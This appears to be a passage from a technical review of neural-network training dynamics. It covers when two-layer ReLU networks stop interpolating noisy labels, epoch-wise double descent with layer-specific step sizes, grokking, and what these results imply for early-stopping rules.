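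Training stops there because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the inputs, which makes every neuron's gradient zero. A neuron active on a different set of inputs could still reduce the training error, but no such neuron exists after alignment. The final training error is about $\sigma^2(1-2d/n)$ and the test error about $\sigma^2(1+2d/n)$. With 5 dimensions, 3,000 examples and $\sigma^2=0.09$, the test error exceeds the noise variance by only 0.0003, so no stopping time could reduce it by more than that.

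The inputs must have a continuous, symmetric distribution with light tails and a covariance close to the identity. The most restrictive assumption is that no input lies near the boundary $\theta\cdot x=0$, which excludes Gaussian inputs. Each output weight must also start at least twice as large as the length of its first-layer vector. This keeps the output weight's sign fixed and ensures that every neuron aligns in time.

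### Where interpolation stopped in experiments

Boursier and Flammarion's experiments dropped the last two restrictions. They trained a network of 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs in 5 dimensions, with noise variance 0.09, for 8 million steps of stochastic gradient descent. On small datasets the network interpolated, and its test error was well above the noise variance. With about 3,000 examples or more, it no longer interpolated and its test error was close to 0.09, even though it still had 20 weights per example at 3,000. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons were closely aligned with the least-squares solution (absolute cosine similarity above 0.9).

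With Gaussian inputs and less restricted initial weights, the results depart slightly from the theorem because a few neurons fail to align, grow later and fit a few individual examples. With 8,000 examples, the training error ended at 0.082, whereas two least-squares fits would leave about 0.0899. The network had therefore fitted about 9% of the noise variance, with little effect on the test error.

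| Target and input dimension | Interpolation stops near | Close to the best fit near |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 dimensions | 2,000 examples | 3,000 examples |
| Linear, 10 dimensions | 10,000 examples | 80,000 examples |
| Five ReLU neurons, 5 dimensions | 2,000 examples | 17,000 examples |

For the linear target, doubling the dimension multiplied the first threshold by about 5 and the second by about 27, whereas the formula $d^3\ln d$ predicts a factor of 11. Two values of the dimension are too few to determine an exponent. Also, at 80,000 examples the network in 10 dimensions had only 1.4 weights per example, so it was barely overparameterised.

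The result may not be specific to ReLU. With GeLU, a smooth activation common in language models, the network failed to interpolate even 500 examples. Theory predicts that an infinitely wide network with a smooth activation would interpolate, so a network with 10,000 neurons is apparently far from that limit. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with the Adam optimiser changed little.

### Orthogonal inputs: one neuron at a time

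With orthogonal inputs, early alignment leaves the neurons pointing in many different directions, and the network ends up interpolating the training data. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analyses gradient flow in this case through all of training, in the limit of very small initial weights.

Each neuron starts out active on a random half of the inputs. It turns towards the sum of the inputs in that half whose labels have the same sign as its output weight, with each input scaled by the size of its label. It then grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the length of that sum. The first neuron to reach a substantial size quickly fits all the examples in its sum. Their errors vanish, so they no longer affect the other neurons, which turn towards the remaining examples. Neurons whose sums included the fitted examples also grow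 more slowly.

The loss therefore falls in steps. On each flat stretch, the network is near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Each drop adds one neuron. If the width is at least of order $\ln n$, training ends with zero training error, which means the network has also fitted the noise. With 1,000 examples divided equally between positive and negative labels, 41 neurons are enough for this to happen with probability above 99%. If all labels are $\pm1$ and $n$ is large, the squared size of the final weights is, with high probability, at most five times the smallest possible.

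*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) had already shown that a network with about $\ln n$ neurons reaches zero training error when random inputs are only nearly orthogonal, with $d$ of order $n^2$. This guarantees interpolation when $n$ is at most of order $\sqrt d$. For a linear target, interpolation fails when $n$ exceeds order $d^3\ln d$. Neither result covers the wide range in between.

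### Seeing each example only once

Keeping the second-layer weights below the size that Montanari and Urbani found necessary for interpolation also prevents a network from fitting the noise. So does single-pass training, which uses each example for one gradient step and then discards it. Because each example is new to the network when it is used, there is no gap between training and test error.

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, studied single-pass training in high dimension. The labels come from a "teacher" network with $M$ neurons, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a "student" with $K\ge M$ neurons learns from them. Without label noise, a student that trains only its first layer eventually reaches zero error. With noise, each step of size $\eta$ moves the weights partly at random. For a sigmoidal activation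 and small $\eta$, the final error is about

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\pi}\Bigl[(K-M)+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\Bigr].$$

The error is half the mean squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noise-free output. With a teacher of 4 neurons, increasing the student from 4 to 8 neurons multiplies the error by 2.7. The surplus neurons aren't needed to match the teacher, but label noise still moves their weights. Theory shows the same dependence on size for linear networks, and simulations show it for ReLU networks.

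When both layers train, a larger student no longer does worse. In a sigmoidal network, several student neurons learn the same teacher neuron and the second layer averages them, which reduces the effect of the noise. For a teacher with one neuron and output weight $v$, the error is about $\eta\sigma^2v^2/(2\sqrt3\,\pi K)$, so doubling the number of student neurons, $K$, halves the error. Large students sometimes stalled before reaching this solution because their neurons were divided unevenly among the teacher's neurons. In linear and ReLU networks, the final error stayed constant as the student grew.

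Noise still causes error in single-pass training, but the error settles at a level set by the step size instead of rising as the network memorises labels. Smaller steps lower that level but require more fresh examples to reach the same training time. When Goldt and colleagues reused a finite dataset and trained only the first layer, their results did not change qualitatively as long as the dataset was large. With smaller datasets, students larger than the teacher reached the lowest final error.

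### When stopping still matters

The theorem on linear targets removes the need for early stopping only when the initial weights are small and there are enough examples. Below the sample threshold, the experimental networks interpolated and predicted much worse than least squares. With large initial weights, fixed-feature theory predicts that a wide enough network will interpolate at any sample size. Boursier and Flammarion did not test this with large datasets because it would take an extremely wide network. The direction of the initial weights also matters. Park and colleagues obtained benign overfitting in fixed dimension, with the network interpolating even when there are many examples, but their result relies on neurons that initially respond only to inputs in a small region of the sphere.

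Early alignment can also prevent a network from learning the signal. Boursier and Flammarion's paper on early alignment gives an example with three inputs near $-1$, 0 and 1, and labels near 1, 0 and 1. Two neurons with bias terms can fit these labels exactly, but with small initial weights a network of any width converges to the least-squares line, which is nearly flat at about 2/3. If the labels contain no noise, this line misses the V shape in the data. Changing the relative sizes of the two layers' initial weights lets the network reach zero training error in this example.

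*When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) reports a similar failure with two ReLU neurons and a noise-free linear target. If the output weights start with opposite signs and the initial weights are small, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn the target exactly. But the loss has infinitely many stationary points at which the network matches the target on half of the inputs and outputs zero on the rest. Runs ended at these points only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens in half of random starts.

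Extra neurons do not always remove such traps. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a three-neuron target for which student networks of every width from three up have a poor local minimum when all second-layer weights are positive. But gradient flow may rarely end at such minima. In simulations with other targets, *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) found that adding one or two neurons was enough to destabilise the poor minima that trapped many networks with exactly as many neurons as the target.

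It is also hard to tell from a finite run whether training has ended. Dan Qiao and co-authors had argued that large steps prevent interpolation by making interpolating solutions unstable. To test this, Boursier and Flammarion continued their run on 8,000 examples for 4 million steps while reducing the step size from 0.01 to about $10^{-8}$. The training error fell only from 0.082 to just above 0.0815, so large steps were not the reason the network failed to interpolate. The test is weaker evidence against the possibility that training was on a long plateau, because the shrinking steps added only about 3,300 units of training time to the 80,000 that had already passed.

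Plateaus can be very long even in small networks. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) shows that in single-pass training with a quadratic activation, extra neurons only modestly shorten the initial plateau. In one of Town and colleagues' runs, six neurons with extremely small initial weights learned 64 orthogonal examples, but the loss did not drop until about 507,000 steps. At 500,000 steps, the run would have appeared to have converged, although the network had not yet fitted a single example.

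## Test errors that fall, rise and fall again

Most rules for early stopping assume that the test error falls to one minimum and then rises. In some training runs it falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. The better-known kind of double descent appears across fully trained models of increasing size, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that early stopping should remove it. The epoch-wise kind happens within a single run, so it directly affects the choice of stopping time.

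### Two U-shaped curves on different clocks

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, show this pattern in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. Preetum Nakkiran and co-authors had reported it earlier and conjectured that longer training makes a model effectively more complex, much as adding parameters does. Heckel and Yilmaz explain it differently. They prove that in linear regression with many more examples than features, the risk is close to a sum of U-shaped curves over training time, one for each feature. If some features vary much less than others, their curves reach their minima much later, and the sum can have two minima.

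For example, let the noise variance of each coefficient be $\epsilon^2=0.05$. Twenty fast modes have eigenvalue 1 and squared coefficient 0.025, so they contain twice as much noise as signal. Ten slow modes have eigenvalue 0.01 and squared coefficient 0.2, four times the noise. Modes with the same eigenvalue and coefficient behave like one larger mode, so the risk is

$$R(t)=\underbrace{0.5\,e^{-2t}+(1-e^{-t})^2}_{\text{fast modes}}+\underbrace{2\,e^{-0.02t}+0.5\,(1-e^{-0.01t})^2}_{\text{slow modes}} .$$

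| Training time | Fast modes | Slow modes | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.44 (first minimum) | 0.33 | 1.98 | 2.32 |
| 4 (peak) | 0.96 | 1.85 | 2.81 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 161 (second minimum) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Convergence | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The first minimum comes when the model has learned a little from the fast modes and almost nothing from the slow ones. Noise in the fast modes then raises the risk, which does not return to 2.32 until $t\approx22$, fifty times as long as it took to reach the first minimum. The second minimum is far better than the first here, whereas in the earlier example with a signal in a slow mode it was worse than no training.

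Total bias falls and total variance rises throughout this run, so the second descent occurs without a late fall in variance. It can also occur without overparameterisation, as in Heckel and Yilmaz's regression simulations, which used 700 features and five or ten times as many examples.

### Giving each mode its own step size

The two groups need different stopping times only because they learn at different speeds. Suppose we multiply the step size for mode $j$ by a factor $s_j$. The one-mode formula then puts every minimum at the same time $t$ if

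$$s_j\,\lambda_j\,t=\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{\theta_j^2}{\epsilon^2}\Bigr).$$

In the example, this means speeding up the slow modes about 400-fold relative to the fast ones. The curves then reach their minima together, and the risk there is $0.33+0.40=0.73$, about half the best risk with a common step size. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that, in their formula, no choice of step sizes gives a lower risk than matching the minima this way. The ideal step sizes depend on the unknown coefficients, so Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning them in practice like any other hyperparameter.

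### The two layers as two clocks

In a network, one can't set a step size for each mode, but one can set it for each layer. Heckel and Yilmaz analyse a wide two-layer ReLU network whose first-layer weights start with standard deviation $\omega$ and whose second-layer weights start at $\pm\nu$. In fixed-feature training, its kernel is

$$\nu^2K_1+\omega^2K_2,$$

where $K_1$ comes from training the first layer and $K_2$ from training the second. Each layer's initial scale therefore sets the speed of the other layer. Larger first-layer weights produce larger features, which speed up the second layer.

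Their theorem bounds the test error by a term that falls with training, a term that rises, and a remainder of order $1/\sqrt n$. The eigenvalues of the combined kernel control both main terms, so the bound can have more than one minimum, but this does not prove that the test error has more than one. The theorem also requires a width of at least order $n^{10}$, which is $10^{20}$ neurons for 100 examples, ignoring constants.

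The evidence for the second descent is a simulation with a linear target and input features whose scales decay geometrically. With $\omega=\nu=1$ and the same step size in both layers, the test error fell, rose and fell again. The largest eigenvalues belonged mostly to the second layer, which therefore learned faster. Reducing only that layer's step size, from 0.00008 to 0.000001, removed the second descent and lowered the best test error.

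The theorem requires $\nu+\omega\le1$, so it does not cover this simulation. The simulation had no label noise, so the rise in test error came from the limited sample of inputs. That rise counts as bias under the convention used here, which holds the inputs fixed.

### When strong correlations set the clock

Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards understanding epoch-wise double descent in two-layer linear neural networks*, connect the second descent to the data more directly. They start the network so that its modes evolve independently, and each coefficient $z_j$ is a product of one weight from each layer. It follows

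$$\frac{dz_j}{dt}=\sqrt{c_j^2+4\eta^2z_j^2}\;\bigl(q_j-\lambda_jz_j\bigr).$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the input in direction $j$, and $q_j$ is a singular value of the matrix of covariances between inputs and labels. The constant $c_j$ measures the imbalance between the layers, and $\eta$ is the geometric mean of their learning rates. The equation extends the two-weight model of Li and Lin to inputs of unequal variance.

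Each coefficient approaches its final value at the rate $\sqrt{c_j^2\lambda_j^2+4\eta^2q_j^2}$. Only the input variance matters when the first layer is frozen ($\eta=0$), and only the covariance with the labels matters when the layers are balanced ($c_j=0$). In the balanced case, two directions with equal input variance can learn at very different speeds, which cannot happen in a one-layer model started from zero with equal learning rates.

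No single mode produces two descents. Olmin and Lindsten derive a necessary condition for two modes to do so together, and it can hold in two ways:

- The first mode's overfitting has begun to level off while the second mode is still improving. This can happen with one layer or two.
- The second mode is still in its slow initial phase when the first mode reaches its minimum. This requires two trained layers, because with one layer every mode learns fastest at the start.

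In a one-layer model whose fast coefficient ends at twice its true value and whose slow coefficient ends at five times its true value, the condition requires the input variances to differ by a factor of at least 6.2. Meeting this condition does not guarantee a second descent. When the modes differed greatly, one error curve tended to dominate the sum and hide the pattern, so the simulations used ten weights in two unequal groups. Increasing one group's input variance produced a second descent in both kinds of model, but increasing that group's covariance with the labels did so only when both layers were trained.

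### Do different clocks explain deep networks?

Heckel and Yilmaz tested their remedy on two deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. In the five-layer network, a smaller step size for the final layer removed the second descent and lowered the best test error. In ResNet-18, a standard deeper network, a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed the second descent. These experiments support the idea that layers learn at different speeds, but changing a layer's step size can also change which features the network learns.

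The paper's measurements suggest that the linear explanation is incomplete. In the linear formula, total bias can only fall during training and total variance can only rise. The appendix reports that the five-layer network's bias increased during training and that its variance itself showed a shape like double descent.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds evidence that a network's features change while its test error is rising, before the second descent begins. A separate linear classifier, trained on the network's features and tested on clean labels, was more accurate than the network, so the features contained information that the output layer did not use. As the test error rose, other measures indicated that the features were getting worse. Noisy labels dominated the updates to the output layer during the second descent, which did not occur when the label noise was removed.

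Unequal class sizes, like added label noise, may trigger a second descent. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), large networks that sorted particle collisions into four classes showed a second descent when trained on 7 million events with unequal class sizes, but not when trained on 800,000 events with equal class sizes. The paper suggests that unequal class sizes change how fast a network learns individual features. However, the unequal dataset was also almost nine times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of class balance.

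### A signal that appears and disappears

Slow modes caused a second descent in the example because they held most of the signal. When slow modes contribute a lot of noise, they can hide a signal that was visible earlier in training. The linear model of Coeurdoux and colleagues shows when this happens. In this model, a signal is visible when it produces an eigenvalue that is separate from those of the noise. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the signal.

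If all directions learn at the same speed and there are as many examples as dimensions, their condition for visibility reduces to

$$\theta>\sqrt{\frac12+\frac{1}{(e^t-1)^2}} .$$

The threshold falls steadily to 0.71, so a signal cannot disappear once it has appeared. If half of the input directions have a tenth of the scale of the others, they learn 100 times more slowly, and the threshold falls at first and then rises. The noise fitted in the weights eventually has ten times the standard deviation in the slow directions that it has in the fast ones.

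A signal weaker than the lowest threshold never appears, one between the lowest and the final threshold appears only for an interval, and one above the final threshold stays. Which case occurs also depends on the spread of the input scales and the amount of data. When the scales are nearly equal, the interval case disappears. With the tenfold spread, the weakest signal visible at any time has strength 1.69 when there are as many examples as dimensions, and about 41 when there is one example per hundred dimensions.

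The signal part of the weights never shrinks in this model. Noise obscures it, whereas in Montanari and Urbani's network the neurons turn away from the hidden direction. Predictions do not necessarily get worse when the signal disappears into the noise. Noise in the slow directions has 100 times the variance in the weights, but inputs vary 100 times less there, so at convergence it adds no more to the prediction error than noise in the fast directions. Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the link between visibility and test error to future work.

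They also simulated a two-layer network with a smooth activation. An eigenvalue aligned with the signal emerged in both layers at the same time, and both later merged back into the noise. In a self-attention model, a building block of language models, one weight matrix had isolated eigenvalues whose directions were perpendicular to the signal, so an isolated eigenvalue alone does not prove that a model has learned.

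### Delayed generalisation

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, is a different pattern in which the test error stays high long after the training error has come close to zero, and then improves. The test error need not fall or rise before this improvement. According to *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), Power and colleagues introduced the phenomenon in 2022 with small algorithmic datasets, and in 2023 Gromov constructed a two-layer network that groks modular arithmetic without explicit regularisation.

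Weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights, is one possible cause. In a linear model with more weights than examples, some components of the initial weights are perpendicular to every training input. They have no effect on the training error but add random errors to test predictions. Litman and Guo show that weight decay of strength $\mu$ shrinks these components in proportion to $e^{-\mu t}$. With $\mu=0.001$, their contribution to the squared test error takes until $t\approx2{,}300$ to fall a hundredfold, even if the model fitted the training data almost immediately.

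*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that gradient descent with weight decay can show the full sequence in ridge regression, and that suitable settings can make the delay before test error improves arbitrarily long. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) obtains a delay in another small model, where irrelevant weights quickly fit the training data while the useful feature grows slowly. In these models, training error is a poor predictor of when test error will improve.

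### Errors that cannot reach a test prediction

Litman and Guo propose a general theory of how fitting the training data affects test predictions. For a network with one output, the errors on $n$ training examples form a vector with $n$ components. Training has reduced the loss in some directions, which they call the signal channel, and not in others, which they call the reservoir. They prove that errors in the reservoir do not affect any test prediction, because these errors never moved the weights and test predictions change only when the weights do.

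The label noise therefore splits into a part in the reservoir, which is harmless, and a part in the signal channel, which causes all the variance. Despite its name, the signal channel contains any noise that training has fitted. The result holds even when features change, for networks of any depth whose outputs are smooth functions of the weights, so strictly speaking it does not cover ReLU networks.

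The exact statement is often uninformative for an overparameterised network. If every eigenvalue of the network's kernel matrix on the training set is positive, training reduces the loss in every direction and the reservoir is empty. An approximate version is more useful. By time $t$, training has barely fitted the directions with tiny eigenvalues, so the noise in them has barely affected test predictions. With fixed features, early stopping limits variance for the same reason.

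The theory is less convincing about benign overfitting, which Litman and Guo describe as noise lying in the reservoir at interpolation. A network that interpolates has fitted all the noise, so none can remain in the reservoir. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, makes the missing distinction between two reasons why a training direction can have little effect on test predictions. Either training has hardly moved along it, or movement along it hardly transfers to new inputs. The second reason fits the earlier linear example, where the model fitted the noise through many weak directions that new inputs scarcely shared.

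Litman and Guo again use a difference in speed to explain grokking with fixed features. In one of their runs, the model fitted the training set at $t=1{,}000$, but its test accuracy stayed at chance until about $t=100{,}000$, when the slow signal modes overtook the fast modes that had fitted noise. They also changed the optimiser to favour parameters whose gradients agree across examples. With this change, a small transformer learning modular division reached 95% test accuracy after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450.

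### An arbitrarily long delay with fixed features

Amir proves that this difference in speed is enough to produce any delay. The simplest construction has two training outputs, with targets $a$ and $b$, which gradient flow fits at rates $\kappa_f$ (fast) and $\kappa_s$ (slow). The test prediction depends only on the slow mode, scaled by a factor $c$. The two losses are

$$\text{training loss}=\tfrac12\bigl(a^2e^{-2\kappa_ft}+b^2e^{-2\kappa_st}\bigr),\qquad \text{test loss}=\tfrac12\,c^2b^2e^{-2\kappa_st}.$$

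Let $a=1$, $b=0.1$, $c=10$, $\kappa_f=1$ and $\kappa_s=0.001$. Both losses start at about 0.5. The training loss reaches 0.01 at $t\approx2.3$, but the test loss does not fall to 0.005 until $t\approx2{,}300$. The delay grows without limit as $\kappa_s$ approaches zero, even though the features never change.

The training loss in this example is low but not zero. About 0.005 of it remains in the slow mode, and this remainder determines the test loss. Reducing the training loss below 0.005 would also take a time of order $1/\kappa_s$.

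Amir's second construction reproduces the sudden jump in accuracy often seen in grokking. Each test input is a number $z$ with size between 1 and 2, and its class is its sign. The model's score is

$$z\,(1-2e^{-\kappa_st})+\tfrac14e^{-\kappa_ft}.$$

At first every prediction is wrong. The first bracket changes sign at $t=(\ln2)/\kappa_s$, when the second term is already tiny, so nearly all predictions become correct at almost the same time. With $\kappa_f=1$ and $\kappa_s=0.05$, accuracy rises from 0% to 100% within 0.01 time units near $t=13.9$. The squared-error loss, measured against the target $z$, falls smoothly from 4.70 to 1.17 before accuracy jumps and hardly changes during the jump.

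Amir chose the test scores to produce this behaviour and presents the result as an existence proof. It shows that grokking can happen without features changing, but features may still change when real networks grok.

### Stopping after the first rise

Of these results, only Heckel and Yilmaz's layer-wise bound and simulation and Olmin and Lindsten's analysis of linear networks specifically concern two-layer networks. The regression formula, the theory of the temporary signal and Amir's constructions describe models that are linear in their weights, so they apply to a two-layer network only to the extent that its features stay fixed.

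Even so, they are enough to make stopping at the first rise in validation error risky. In the worked example, that rule gives a risk of 2.32, whereas training longer lowers it to 1.40. Waiting for an improvement before stopping helps only if the wait is long enough, and here training must run fifty times longer before the risk falls below the first minimum. A safer approach is to continue well past the first rise, save the weights at times spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and keep those with the lowest validation error. If such a long run is impractical, tuning the layers' step sizes separately may bring the minima closer together.

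In grokking, the validation error may stay flat instead of rising, so a rule that stops after a period without improvement can also end training too early. Tracking validation loss as well as accuracy can help. In Amir's classification example, the loss falls steadily while accuracy is still zero.

Training error cannot replace validation data. Amir gives an example in which a network, during a single training run, learns the correct output for one test input but never changes its wrong output for another.
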